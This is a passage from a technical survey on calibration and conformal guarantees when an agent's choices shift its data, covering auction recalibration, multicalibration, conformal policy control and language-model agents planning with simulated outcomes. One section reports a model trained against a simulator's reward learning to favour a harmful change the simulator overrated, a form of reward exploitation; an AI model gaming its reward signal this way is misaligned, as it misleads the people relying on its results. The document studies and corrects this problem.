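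Another difficulty is that recalibrating changes what the system chooses next. *On Calibrated Predictions for Auction Selection Mechanisms* (McMahan and Muralidharan, 2012) gives an example with two ads that share a single predicted click rate. People click on ad A 70% of the time, and its advertiser bids 4 per click. They click on ad B 10% of the time, and its advertiser bids 2. Showing an ad costs 1, so the system shows it if the bid times the predicted rate is at least 1.

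If the system predicts a rate of 0.7, it shows both ads and observes an average rate of 0.4. It lowers the prediction to 0.4, which removes ad B, and then observes a rate of 0.7. It raises the prediction back to 0.7, and the cycle repeats forever. No prediction that leads the system to show ads is calibrated on the ads shown. More data would not help, because the example assumes that the system measures every rate exactly.

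Even when recalibration settles down, it can settle on a bad policy. Another of their examples, with numbers filled in, has three kinds of ad:

| Ads | True click rate | Bid | Shown if the prediction is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 100% | 1.90 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0% | 1.80 | 0.56 |

At a prediction of 0.54, the system shows the first two kinds of ad and earns 90 after costs. But people click on almost every ad shown, so the system raises its prediction to 0.995. It then also shows the ads nobody clicks on, which lowers the observed click rate to 0.5. At a prediction of 0.5, the system shows only the first kind, which people click on half the time, so the prediction is calibrated but the system earns nothing.

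McMahan and Muralidharan prove that some calibrated prediction also maximizes value if the bid and the search provide no information about click rates beyond what the raw prediction provides. This is close to the condition for calibration to survive selection. In the two-ad example, separate predictions of 0.7 and 0.1 would end the cycle. Somani and colleagues recommend refitting their correction periodically, because it weakens the loop without eliminating it. The new scores still affect which ads survive.

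### Decision calibration

One response is to require more than ordinary calibration before deployment. A model that predicts several possible outcomes can have calibrated confidence in the most likely one and still mislead a decision maker. Suppose the robot's model predicts that 70% of trips will be on time, 25% will be late and 5% will end in a spill. If 70% are in fact on time but 5% are late and 25% end in a spill, the model's confidence in "on time" is calibrated. But someone who counts a delay as a loss of 1 and a spill as a loss of 10 would expect an average loss of 0.75 per trip, when the actual average is 2.55.

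Calibrating all the probabilities jointly would prevent this, but the data required grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, propose decision calibration, which requires only that the forecasts be right on average wherever they lead to the same action. For each action a, it requires

average of (predicted probabilities − actual outcome) × [1 if the rule picks a, otherwise 0] = 0.

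This must hold for every rule that minimizes expected loss under some loss function with a given number of actions. The condition guarantees that decision makers can calculate their average loss correctly in advance, and that none of them would do better with a rule designed for a different loss function. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) adds that acting as if such a forecast were true is the best protection against the worst case its calibration allows.

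Zhao and colleagues achieve decision calibration by repeatedly finding the decision rule whose actions have the largest average errors and shifting the forecasts to remove those errors. The number of labelled cases needed grows only polynomially with the numbers of actions and outcomes. They tested the method on skin-lesion images with seven possible diagnoses. Before the correction, a hospital deciding whether to treat would generally have had much higher losses than the model predicted, and afterwards the predicted and actual losses almost matched. On a set of photographs with 1,000 categories, the benefit was smaller and overfitting was a bigger problem, even with 40,000 images for recalibration.

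Later work found other obstacles. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally hard even with two actions. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) shows that the number of samples needed just to check it grows at least as fast as the square root of the outcome's dimension.

Decision calibration covers choices that depend only on the forecast. It doesn't cover the planner that favoured the locked door, because that planner used a fact the forecast left out. It also assumes that the action doesn't affect the outcome being forecast. That assumption suits a doctor deciding whether to treat a lesion, whose diagnosis is already fixed, better than a robot whose route determines what happens to it.

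### Multicalibration

Multicalibration covers choices that depend on other features, provided someone included those features when correcting the model. It began as a fairness requirement that forecasts be reliable within many overlapping groups of people as well as overall. Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, use a version with a class of weighting functions c and a tolerance α. If p(x) is the forecast for input x and y is the outcome, then every c in the class must satisfy

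|average of c(x) × (y − p(x))| ≤ α.

The stronger and more common version requires calibration at each forecast value within each group, so it also covers choices that depend on both group membership and the forecast.

If the engineers include "goes through the door" as a group, the corrected model must give those 50 routes a 0% chance and the other 950 a 94.7% chance. Its average forecast for the planner's 60 picks is then 16%, close to the actual 17%.

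Kim and colleagues show that the same condition protects against covariate shift. The average error in a new population equals the average of (y − p(x)) in the old one, weighted by the density ratio, as in importance weighting. If the density ratio belongs to the class of weighting functions, this average can't exceed α. One multicalibrated model therefore works for every population whose density ratio is in the class, while importance weighting requires a new estimate of the ratio for each population. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) extends the result by showing when multicalibration itself carries over, not just the accuracy of the average forecast.

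They tested this on two US health surveys with different mixes of people. They fitted a model to one survey and used it to predict the average 15-year death rate in the other. A standard model was off by 1.1 percentage points, a multicalibrated one by 0.5, and importance weighting by 2.4. For people aged 18 to 24, multicalibration reduced the standard model's error from 6.0 points to 1.8.

The protection depends on choosing the right class. In a second experiment, on forecasting voting rates after increasingly strong artificial shifts, a model corrected with decision trees did well when a decision tree had generated the shift but had considerable error when a logistic formula had. Engineers who don't know which features a search will exploit have the same difficulty. The theorem also concerns covariate shift, so it doesn't cover people who change their behavior in response to the agent.

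The guarantee is much weaker when the agent is very selective. If the class includes the function that is 1 for chosen cases and 0 for the rest, the mean error among the chosen cases is at most α/π, where π is the fraction of cases the agent chooses. With α = 0.01, the mean error for an agent that picks 6% of cases could be as high as about 17 percentage points. If the agent picks one case in 1,000, the bound is 1,000 percentage points, which is useless because the error can't exceed 100.

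Reducing α takes a lot of data. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), the number of samples required for the stronger version grows as 1/α³, apart from logarithmic factors, compared with 1/α² for ordinary calibration. If an agent picks half as large a fraction of cases, α must also be halved to keep the same bound, which takes about eight times as much data. The number of groups matters much less, since the requirement grows only with its logarithm. For a small, fixed set of groups, the rate is 1/α², as it is for ordinary calibration.

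Large systems use multicalibration despite these data requirements. *MCGrad* (2025) describes a method that Meta has used on hundreds of models. Engineers list the features that matter, and the method finds groups based on them. In randomized tests, it significantly outperformed a standard recalibration method on 24 of 27 models. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, apply a similar idea to prediction sets, the subject of the next section. They warn that prediction sets with correct average coverage can still underestimate the uncertainty about the most promising drug compounds, presumably the ones a chemist would pick.

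### Selective calibration

A system can also decline to rely on forecasts that seem untrustworthy. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) adds a gate that accepts or rejects each case, and requires the model to be calibrated on the accepted ones. The gate can accept cases whose outcomes are uncertain. If a patient's true risk of lung cancer is 30%, a forecast of 30% leaves the outcome uncertain but is reliable as a probability, and a doctor would want to see it.

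In the simplest example, a yes-or-no feature marks whether the model's confidence is right or too low by a fixed amount. A gate that accepts only the reliable cases removes all the calibration error. In practice, the gate is a small neural network that uses the model's confidence and several measures of how unusual the input is. Training penalizes the gate for accepting cases with similar confidence whose outcomes don't match that confidence. The developers also set a minimum share of cases it must accept. The gate trains on altered data, such as distorted images, to prepare for unfamiliar conditions.

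Fisch and colleagues tested the gate on corrupted photographs and on lung scans from a hospital outside the training data. Across a range of acceptance rates, it reduced calibration error by 18–25% compared with standard methods such as accepting the most confident forecasts. They had 6,282 scans for training the gate but give no general formula for how much data it needs. They say it isn't guaranteed to work under new kinds of change.

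The definition covers only the gate's own selection. A gate that accepted all 1,000 of the robot's candidate routes would satisfy it perfectly, because the score was calibrated on them. But the planner could still pick the 50 with the locked door. To protect the robot, the engineers would have to train the gate on the routes the planner picks, or on altered data that happen to favour the same door.

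## Statistical guarantees for actions the system picks itself

Conformal prediction puts a margin around each forecast and guarantees how often the true value will fall within it, even if the model behind the forecast is poor. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered it in the 1990s. The basic version's guarantee applies only to cases the system had no part in choosing, but researchers have since extended it to cases the system picks.

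### How conformal prediction works

Suppose the robot's learned model predicts travel times, and the engineers want an interval that contains the true time on 90% of trips. They run 99 trips not used to fit the model and record the size of the model's error on each. If the 90th smallest error is 0.8 minutes, they turn every forecast into an interval of plus or minus 0.8 minutes.

The next trip's error and the 99 recorded ones make 100 errors. If every ordering of them is equally likely, a property statisticians call exchangeability, the new error has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the interval contains the true time. In general, with n recorded errors and a target coverage of 1 − α, the engineers take the error whose rank is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The coverage holds even if the model predicts badly, although the intervals are then wide.

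The argument breaks down if the recorded trips mostly used the corridor and the robot then chooses the lift.

### Weighting by density ratios

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) fixes this when the density ratio is known. The method weights each recorded error in proportion to its ratio. It also adds the new trip to the list with its own weight and an infinite error, because the real error isn't known yet.

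In the engineers' 1,000 test trips, the robot took the lift 50 times. If it now always takes the lift, only the errors from those 50 trips count. Each of them gets weight 1/51, as does the infinite error, so a 90% interval uses the 46th smallest lift error. With only eight lift trips, the 90% point would fall on the infinite error, and the interval would be infinitely wide, which is correct but useless.

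Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, using 5,000 random splits of the data. Ordinary 90% intervals covered 90.2% of outcomes when the distribution of inputs stayed the same and 82.2% when it changed. Weighting with the exact ratios raised coverage to 90.8%, although coverage varied more from split to split because fewer cases had most of the total weight.

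### When the system's own data decide what it tries

These weights assume that the new inputs don't depend on the recorded data. But an agent that learns from its log uses those data to decide what to try next. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call this feedback covariate shift. Their main example is an engineer who trains a model on measured proteins and then uses it to propose a better one. They define the shift in three steps:

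1. The training cases come independently from one distribution.
2. Those cases determine a new distribution of inputs.
3. The system draws its next input from the new distribution, and the outcome depends on the input in the same way as before.

Their solution imagines swapping the new case with each old one. An old case with input x gets a weight proportional to

(probability of picking x after training on the swapped data) / (probability of x in the original data).

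Suppose the robot chose the lift mainly because of one quick ride in its log. If a slow ride had replaced that quick ride, the robot would probably not have picked the lift, so the method gives that ride a small weight. Since the new outcome is unknown, the method repeats the calculation for every possible outcome. It keeps the outcomes whose errors are not unusually large compared with the weighted errors of the other cases. The guarantee holds for any prediction model, but it requires knowing how likely the system was to pick each input.

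When an agent acts for many rounds, each choice can depend on everything before it. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, prove that conformal prediction can in principle handle any joint distribution with a density f. Given the observed cases but not their order, the weight of case i is the probability that it came last:

(sum of f over orderings with i last) / (sum of f over all orderings).

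For example, suppose a robot picks its first route by coin toss, then repeats that route with probability 0.9 if the trip was on time and 0.1 if it was late. Its two trips were an on-time corridor trip and a late lift trip. If the corridor trip came first, the robot switched routes after an on-time trip, which has probability 0.1. If the lift trip came first, it switched after a late trip, which has probability 0.9. The corridor trip therefore gets a weight of 0.9 for coming second, compared with 0.5 if the data were exchangeable. Each route's chance of being on time cancels out, so calculating the weights requires only the robot's policy.

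Twenty trips have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, so the general formula is impractical. Prinster and colleagues derive versions that need less computation for shifts that an agent itself causes. In simulated protein design and active learning, these versions kept their coverage when the existing methods the researchers tested did not.

### Coverage for the cases a system selects

When a system picks cases from an existing list, average coverage can be misleading, for the same reason that calibration can fail after selection. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites an analysis of drug-discovery data in which prediction sets were meant to miss the truth 1% of the time, but more than 30% of the sets that labelled a compound "active" were wrong.

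Jin and Ren therefore require coverage conditional on selection:

probability that the set contains the outcome, given that the system selected the case ≥ 1 − α.

These methods achieve the guarantee by using only the calibration cases that the system would also have selected. Suppose the planner picks the route with the shortest predicted time, 4 minutes, and the next shortest is 4.2 minutes. A calibration trip qualifies if its predicted time was below 4.2 minutes, because the planner would have picked it in place of the chosen route. If 15 of 1,000 trips qualify, a 90% interval uses the largest of their errors. If fewer than nine qualify, the interval is infinitely wide. A more selective planner therefore needs more calibration trips.

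This method requires a selection rule that ignores the order of the calibration data, but a system that runs continuously often selects cases based on what happened earlier. In *Online Selective Conformal Prediction with Asymmetric Rules*, Zheng and Jin (2026) reorder all the data at random many times and keep only the orderings that lead to the same selection. They then compare the new case's error with the errors of the cases that come last in those orderings. The data must still be exchangeable, so the system can choose which cases to give a prediction set for, but not which cases occur.

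A system may also select repeatedly from the same data. For example, a planner might drop the routes that fail one check, refit its model and apply a second check to the remaining routes. *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that reusing calibration cases at the second stage can break the guarantee.

In the smallest example, 40 calibration cases have scores spread uniformly between 0 and 1. The first stage is meant to keep the lower half, and the second to keep the upper half of what remains. A new case should therefore pass both stages a quarter of the time, but it passes only 10 times in 41, or 24.4%, because the calibration case that sets the first threshold always passes it, while a new case might not.

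Refitting can do more damage, because the new model may fit the reused cases unusually well. If u of the surviving cases are reused, f are fresh and the threshold is the r-th smallest score, coverage in the worst case is

(r − u) / (f + 1), or zero if u is larger than r.

With 99 fresh cases, the 90th smallest score gives 90% coverage. With 50 reused cases and 49 fresh ones, the same rank guarantees only 80% coverage, and with 80 reused and 19 fresh, only 50%. *COINS* (2026), an earlier multi-stage method, assumes that the data remain exchangeable once the scoring functions are known. This kind of refitting can violate that assumption.

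Yang and colleagues restore the guarantee by setting aside a fresh group of calibration cases for each stage, which takes more data. In a simulated supply chain with three stages, their stock levels met all three requirements 81.98% of the time, against a target of 81.82%. The average cost was 5.5% lower than with a Bonferroni correction.

### Choosing a policy with a limited risk

The methods so far measure how reliable forecasts are for a policy or selection rule that has already been chosen. Engineers may also want to use the data to choose the policy. If they estimate each candidate's risk by importance weighting and pick the most ambitious one that looks safe, the optimizer's curse makes them more likely to pick a policy whose estimated risk is too low by chance.

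Suppose 20 policies each have a true risk of 15%, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. There is an 89% chance that at least one policy will have an estimated risk below 10%. Earlier conformal guarantees applied to a policy fixed in advance, so they don't cover a policy chosen because its estimated risk is low.

*Conformal Policy Control* builds the choice into the calibration. The method starts from a safe policy π₀, whose average loss is within the user's tolerance α, and an optimized policy π, which may be unsafe. It combines them using a cap β:

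capped policy(a | x) ∝ min( π(a | x), β × π₀(a | x) ).

Suppose the robot breaks a safety rule on 2% of corridor trips, 10% of lift trips and 50% of waiting-room trips. The safe policy picks these routes with probabilities of 95%, 4% and 1%, and the optimized policy with 10%, 60% and 30%.

| Cap β | Corridor | Lift | Waiting room | Trips that break a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (safe policy) | 95% | 4% | 1% | 2.8% |
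| 1 | 67% | 27% | 7% | 7.3% |
| 2 | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 29% | 57% | 14% | 13.4% |
| 30 (optimized policy) | 10% | 60% | 30% | 21.2% |

If the tolerance is 10%, the best cap is 2. The engineers don't know the rates in the last column, but they have a log of trips under the safe policy. They also know how often each capped policy would take each route, so they can reweight the log to estimate each policy's risk. To be cautious, they add one imaginary trip with the worst possible loss and the largest weight. They start from the smallest cap and raise it step by step, stopping before the estimated risk exceeds the tolerance.

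Suppose the log has 1,000 trips that match the true rates exactly. At β = 2, each corridor trip has a weight of 0.53 and every other trip has a weight of 10. The weights sum to 1,000, and trips that broke a rule account for 100 of that. Including the imaginary trip, the estimated risk is 110 / 1,010, or 10.9%, which is too high. The search stops at a cap of about 1.63, where the true risk is 9.2%.

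For a language model, there are far too many possible outputs to add up and rescale the capped probabilities. Rejection sampling avoids this step. The system draws an action from the optimized policy and accepts it with probability

min( 1, β × π₀(a | x) / π(a | x) ).

If the robot rejects the action, it draws again. At β = 2, it would always accept the corridor but accept the lift only 13% of the time, and it would need five draws per trip on average. When β is small, drawing from the safe policy can be more efficient.

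The cap still depends on the log, so the guarantee includes an extra term:

average loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε.

Here B is the largest possible loss, and ε measures the relative change in the cap when one calibration case replaces another. With α = 0.1, B = 1 and ε = 0.02, the bound is 11.8%. A 1% change in the cap changes the probability of any action by at most about 1%, so the policy is stable if the cap is stable. The theorem assumes exact weights, but in practice the method approximates them by treating all past policies as one mixture, and it estimates the largest weight from samples.

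### Tests and limits of policy control

The first test of policy control used active learning on three datasets, covering robot-arm movements, wing noise and healthcare use. The learner preferred inputs with high predictive variance, and the researchers made unusual inputs likely to be forbidden, so this preference led it toward forbidden queries. The method kept violations at the risk target of 0.2 on all three datasets while the model's test error fell. In some cases the final error was lower than without the control.

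In the second test, a small language model designed sequences of 32 symbols for an artificial task that imitates protein engineering. Without the control, the share of proposals that broke the task's rules quickly rose above 80%. The control let the researchers hold that share down and still improve the designs. Moderate control, with tolerances above 0.6, worked slightly better than none, probably because it wasted fewer trials. Such tolerances would be far too lax if a violation could hurt someone.

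The guarantee is an average over situations and calibration data. At β = 2, the robot meets its 10% tolerance, but it takes one trip in ten through the waiting room, and half of those trips break a rule. The method requires a starting policy that is safe, action probabilities that the system can calculate, and situations that stay similar over time.

The capped policy can almost never take an action that the safe policy almost never takes. If the safe policy takes the stairs once in a million trips, the capped policy at β = 2 takes them at most ten times in a million, even if the stairs are safe and fast. A 10% quantilizer has the same tenfold limit. A developer can make the safe policy take every action with some small probability, but that alone provides almost no data about the rare actions.

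A different guarantee limits how often a system makes someone worse off than if it had done nothing. Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, consider a treatment that helps 60% of a group and harms the other 40% equally. A policy that maximizes the average result treats everyone. Their policy treats a person only if a conformal test finds strong enough evidence against harm. Since nobody can observe the same person both with and without the treatment, the test uses observable substitutes for harm. In randomized experiments with known assignment probabilities, it guarantees that

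probability that the system treats a person and the treatment harms them ≤ α.

This average covers everyone, including people the system doesn't treat. If α is 5% and the system treats 10% of people, the bound allows up to half of the treated people to be harmed.

### When outcomes respond to the policy

All of these methods assume that an action leads to the same distribution of outcomes whichever policy chose it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) drop that assumption in *Performative Prediction* and let each model θ produce its own distribution of data, D(θ). They call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data it produces, so that retraining on that data would not change it. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower loss when each is measured on the data it produces.

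One of the paper's examples is a coin whose chance of heads depends on the forecast. Suppose the chance is 60% plus 0.3 percentage points for every point the forecast is above 50%. A forecast of 60% then raises the true chance to 63%. Retraining on the new data gives a forecast of 63%, which raises the chance to 63.9%, and the process settles at 64.3%, where the forecast is both stable and calibrated.

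But the optimal forecast is 75%. It makes the true chance 67.5%, so the forecast is miscalibrated by 7.5 percentage points on the high side. Its average squared error is still lower, at 0.225 compared with 0.230, because it pushes the coin further from even odds and makes the outcome easier to predict.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

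Conformal guarantees for this setting are recent. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) found no earlier work on controlling risk when data respond to the model. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, give a lower bound on coverage at the stable point. They write L for the largest change in the data, in total variation distance, per unit change in the model. If engineers retrain until the model is within a distance d of the stable one, then calibrate on fresh data with a coverage target of 1 − α, coverage at the stable point is at least 1 − α − L × d.

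If L is below 1, the data required grows roughly as 1/(1 − L)², so it is about four times as much at L = 0.5 as at L = 0, and about 100 times as much at L = 0.9. If L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee coverage in every such environment unless it sometimes gives sets that contain every possible answer. The proof compares a world where the chance of an event is always slightly above the forecast with one where it is always slightly below. The two worlds produce almost the same data at any one forecast, but the stable points are near 1 in the first and near 0 in the second.

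In one example, a bank lends to people who score above a cut-off, and a loan changes a person's chance of repaying by λ. If the density of scores is at most B, then L = λB. When λ is 0.2 and scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, B is 1 and L is 0.2. If B is instead 4 because many applicants have scores near the cut-off, L is 0.8 and the bank needs about 25 times as much data as it would if loans did not affect repayment.

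### Planning among people who react

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2025) applies conformal prediction to a car that must avoid a pedestrian. The planner predicts the pedestrian's path and keeps the car outside a safety radius around it. After each round of driving, the planner can measure the radius q that would have contained 90% of the real paths. But if it adopts that radius, the car will drive differently, and the pedestrian will react differently.

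Their method adds a margin for this reaction. Let κ bound how much the pedestrian's path can change per metre of change in the radius. When the measured radius is smaller than the current one, the next radius is

(q + κ × current radius) / (1 + κ).

In a second experiment, a drone flew among five others. The initial radius was 8 metres, the measured radius was about 1.31 metres, and κ was 0.6. The formula gives a radius of 3.82 metres for the next round, and by the fifth update the radius had fallen to about 1 metre.

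In the car simulation, coverage means that the pedestrian stayed within the radius, so a miss was not necessarily a collision. The method kept coverage at its 90% target while reducing the radius. When the planner adopted the measured radius without adjustment after each round, coverage fell to near zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the radius settled. In the drone experiment, even the unadjusted method avoided collisions. The other drones had also learned to avoid collisions and probably reacted little to the change in policy.

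The guarantee requires a safe initial radius and a correct bound on how strongly others react, which may be hard to establish when the others are people. The proof that the radius converges also requires κ to be below one third. The drone experiment used a κ of 0.6, so the theorem doesn't explain why the radius settled in that experiment.

### Language models that read one another's answers

A system's scores can also change when the question stays the same. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, 2026) calibrated prediction sets for language models that answered multiple-choice questions on their own. The models then saw the same questions with invented messages in which other models all gave the same wrong answer. Coverage fell from 90% to 74%, because the models assigned less probability to the correct answer. When the messages all gave the correct answer, coverage rose to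 about 94%.

Reweighting the questions can't fix this, because their distribution hasn't changed. If the developers treated the messages as part of the input, this would be an ordinary covariate shift, but they still couldn't correct for it by reweighting a calibration set in which every model answered alone, because that set contains no cases with messages.

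## How language-model agents choose when they cannot predict the outcome

A language-model agent acts by writing text that a program carries out, such as a terminal command or an instruction to click on a web page. Because language models work by predicting text, the agent can also use one to predict an action's result before taking it.

### Simulating an action in words

The agent describes the situation and a proposed action, and the model writes what would probably happen next. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) calls a model used in this way a language world model:

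predicted observation = f(instructions, observations so far, actions so far including the proposed one)

In one example, an agent runs a Python script and the model predicts the error message that appears when the computer runs out of memory. In another, an agent taps "Buy Now" in a phone app and the model predicts the checkout screen.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, use such forecasts in a cycle:

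1. The agent drafts an action.
2. The system looks up similar earlier actions and what followed them.
3. The model uses these records to predict the result of the draft.
4. The agent reads the forecast and keeps or changes its action.
5. The system carries out the action and adds the real result to its records.

### Plans that work better in the simulator

Researchers usually can't check a forecast for an action that nobody took. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players command armies and fleets and compete for supply centers across Europe. The players write their orders in secret, and the rules then resolve them all together, so a rules engine can calculate what any set of orders would have led to.

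Their data contain 940,000 transitions from one board to the next, taken from games between people. They trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, on 20,000 samples and also tested OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol without extra training. Each model predicted the next board from either all the players' orders or only the agent's. The table also shows how often the agent's plans succeeded, meaning that the agent had at least as many supply centers after ten phases of play as at the start.

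| Simulator | Orders it receives | Whole next board correct | Success inside the simulator | Success when replayed in the engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | All players' | 65.1% | 55.6% | 50.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Agent's only | 20.8% | 82.8% | 42.2% |
| GPT-6-Sol | All players' | 40.5% | 41.0% | 41.4% |
| GPT-6-Sol | Agent's only | 7.5% | 83.6% | 39.8% |

Without the other players' orders, Qwen3-8B predicted only 1.8% of boards correctly in movement phases, when units collide. Assuming that the other players did nothing was about as accurate. Training on sixteen times as much data raised overall accuracy to 93.8% when the model was given all the orders, but only to 24.4% when it was given just the agent's own.

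The same program, DipNet, chose the agent's orders every time, so the success figures don't yet show that the agent selects overrated plans. DipNet succeeded in 65.0% of games when it played directly in the engine and 82.8% of games simulated by Qwen3-8B, so the simulator makes the game look too easy even without a search for good plans. The replays went worse than direct play partly because the agent followed its old orders while its opponents reacted to the real board.

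### More candidates, but no better results

A second experiment did test selection. At each movement phase, the agent drew several candidate sets of orders from DipNet, and the simulator predicted the board after each one. The agent then chose the set with the best predicted result, judged mainly by supply centers. For the simulator, Ni and colleagues used a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, which they had trained on 320,000 transitions, and they gave it up to 32 candidates. When the simulator received only the agent's orders, the predicted gain of the chosen set rose with the number of candidates, but the real gain did not.

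This is direct evidence that the agent selects overrated actions. The engine measured what each chosen set really achieved, and the simulator stayed the same. If the simulator had overestimated every set's gain by the same amount, the gap between predicted and real gains would not have widened as candidates were added. Better sets were also available, since adding candidates raised the real gain when the simulator was given everyone's orders. With ten candidates, the agent then did nearly as well as one that used the engine itself.

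A simplified example shows how hidden orders can produce this result. Suppose each candidate attack captures a center only if a neighbor leaves it undefended, which happens 30% of the time. The simulator predicts the neighbor's orders separately for each attack, and it predicts "undefended" 30% of the time. With one candidate, the predicted and real gains both average 0.3 centers. With ten candidates, there is a 97% chance that at least one looks certain to succeed. The agent picks that one, but it still succeeds only 30% of the time.

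Another of their tests suggests that the simulator makes separate guesses. Ni and colleagues changed the agent's orders in ways that did not affect the next board. Qwen3-8B still predicted a different board in 60% of these cases when it was given only the agent's orders, compared with 29% when it was given everyone's. Ni and colleagues recommend planning against a range of possible moves by the other players. In the simplified example, averaging over many guesses would give every attack its true value of 0.3.

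The selection result comes from one game against six opponents that all followed DipNet, which imitates human players and always makes the same move in the same position. Human opponents might learn to exploit an agent that overrates its attacks. The hidden orders caused most of the difficulty, so an agent working alone on a computer might do better. The experiment also doesn't measure drift as defined earlier, which would require comparing the simulator's errors on chosen and rejected sets.

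Ni and colleagues' second dataset comes from Polymarket, a market where people bet on future events. The models predicted whether a price would rise, fall or stay the same over the next hour. On recorded trades, given only the agent's orders, Qwen3-8B was right 60% of the time and GPT-6-Sol 49%. The researchers then reversed the agent's orders and checked whether the forecast moved the way prices usually move after such orders. GPT-6-Sol's forecast did so in 84% of cases and Qwen3-8B's in only 52%. Qwen3-8B was thus more accurate on typical trades but worse at predicting the effect of a changed action. However, a market can't be replayed with different orders, so the test relied on average past price movements, which may not show what the orders caused.

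### Testing the proposals a simulator rates highest

The same problem can build up when a simulator supplies the rewards for training. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose changes to how other language models are trained. Testing one proposal can take 45 hours on a high-end chip, so they had GPT-6-Sol predict each proposal's benefit from the records of 100 real experiments. They then rewarded the model for the proposals with the highest predicted benefit.

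With fixed records, the simulator's accuracy at picking the better of two proposals fell from 72% early in training to 37% by step 128, below the 50% expected from guessing. In one case, it predicted a benefit of 0.7 to 1.25 units from a change that actually caused a loss of 1.46. By step 64, that change made up 79% of the proposals for the model family concerned, up from 30%.

As a remedy, Lin and colleagues paused training three times, ran some of the proposals that the simulator rated highest, and added the real outcomes to the simulator's records. After the first update, the harmful change's share fell to 8%. At step 96, the gap between predicted and real rewards was 0.85, compared with about 2.0 for the simulator with fixed records.

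Testing proposals during training helped only when it targeted the top-rated ones. On new tasks, testing those gave an average real gain of 17.06 thousandths of a bit per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Testing randomly chosen proposals gave 10.84, less than the 14.76 from adding 100 more records before training and none afterwards. A bandit agent corrects its overestimates in the same way as the targeted tests, by trying the option that looks best and recording what happens.

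### Agents that settle too early

Researchers more often find that language-model agents explore too little when they choose without comparing many simulated outcomes. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (Krishnamurthy et al., 2024) raises this question for models that learn only from their prompt. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein et al., 2025) examines three failures in bandit problems and tic-tac-toe: models chose greedily, repeated actions that appeared often in the prompt, and failed to act on what they knew.

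*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) had an agent delegate work to one of two other agents in each of 50 rounds. In most of the 30 runs, the agent settled on one within the first few rounds and kept choosing it, often when it was the worse of the two. An upper-confidence-bound rule tried both and then mostly used the better one.

Newer models have similar trouble. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026) tested how agents use a limited number of noisy measurements before a final choice, and separated the losses due to exploration from those due to the final selection. Exploration caused the larger loss for GPT-6.1 Sol (0.93, versus 0.16 for selection), Claude Opus 4.7 (1.02 versus 0.12) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.70 versus 0.38). All the models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so they might do better with more reasoning.

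But reasoning doesn't always help. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92% of their traces, but the strength of their stated intention to explore did not correlate with how rare or novel their chosen action was. Letting the models reason kept them closer to what they had already tried.

Some evidence points the other way. *Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers* (2026) compared Claude models with a standard Bayesian optimizer, a program that chooses what to try next by weighing each option's estimated value and uncertainty. On one test, the Claude models that worked over several turns got much closer to the best possible value than the optimizer. On another, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse than random search. Success at optimization also doesn't prove that a model explores well, since it may already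 know roughly where to look.

Training may be part of the reason agents explore too little. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) let agents explore simulated environments for up to 100 steps without giving them a task. Qwen3-4B reached 28.5% of the checkpoints on average, but only 18.8% after training that rewarded it for completing tasks. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) likewise attributes this to training that favors finishing in few steps. But Schmied and colleagues used training to increase exploration, by rewarding models for good results in tasks where exploring helps.

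An agent that explores too little may be ignoring uncertainty, as a greedy agent does, rather than avoiding it. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests avoidance more directly by having models choose between a gamble with a 50% chance of winning and an urn with the same prize but an unstated chance. Two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and Olmo3-7B, preferred the known gamble, although steering them toward sadness made their choices more neutral. It isn't clear whether larger models share this preference or if it affects how models act in longer tasks.

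Greedy choice could explain both the overrated Diplomacy orders, through the optimizer's curse, and the early commitments, through the hot stove effect.

### Hiding uncertain forecasts

An agent might do better to ignore a forecast that is likely to be wrong. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' system therefore shows the agent a forecast only if its confidence passes a threshold:

confidence = exp(average log probability of the forecast's tokens)

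Measuring a forecast's confidence by the geometric mean of its token probabilities can hide the uncertainty that matters most. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that a language model produces one at a time. If a forecast has 19 tokens with a probability of 95% and one with a probability of 10%, its confidence is still about 85%, even if the uncertain token is the one that distinguishes an open door from a locked one.

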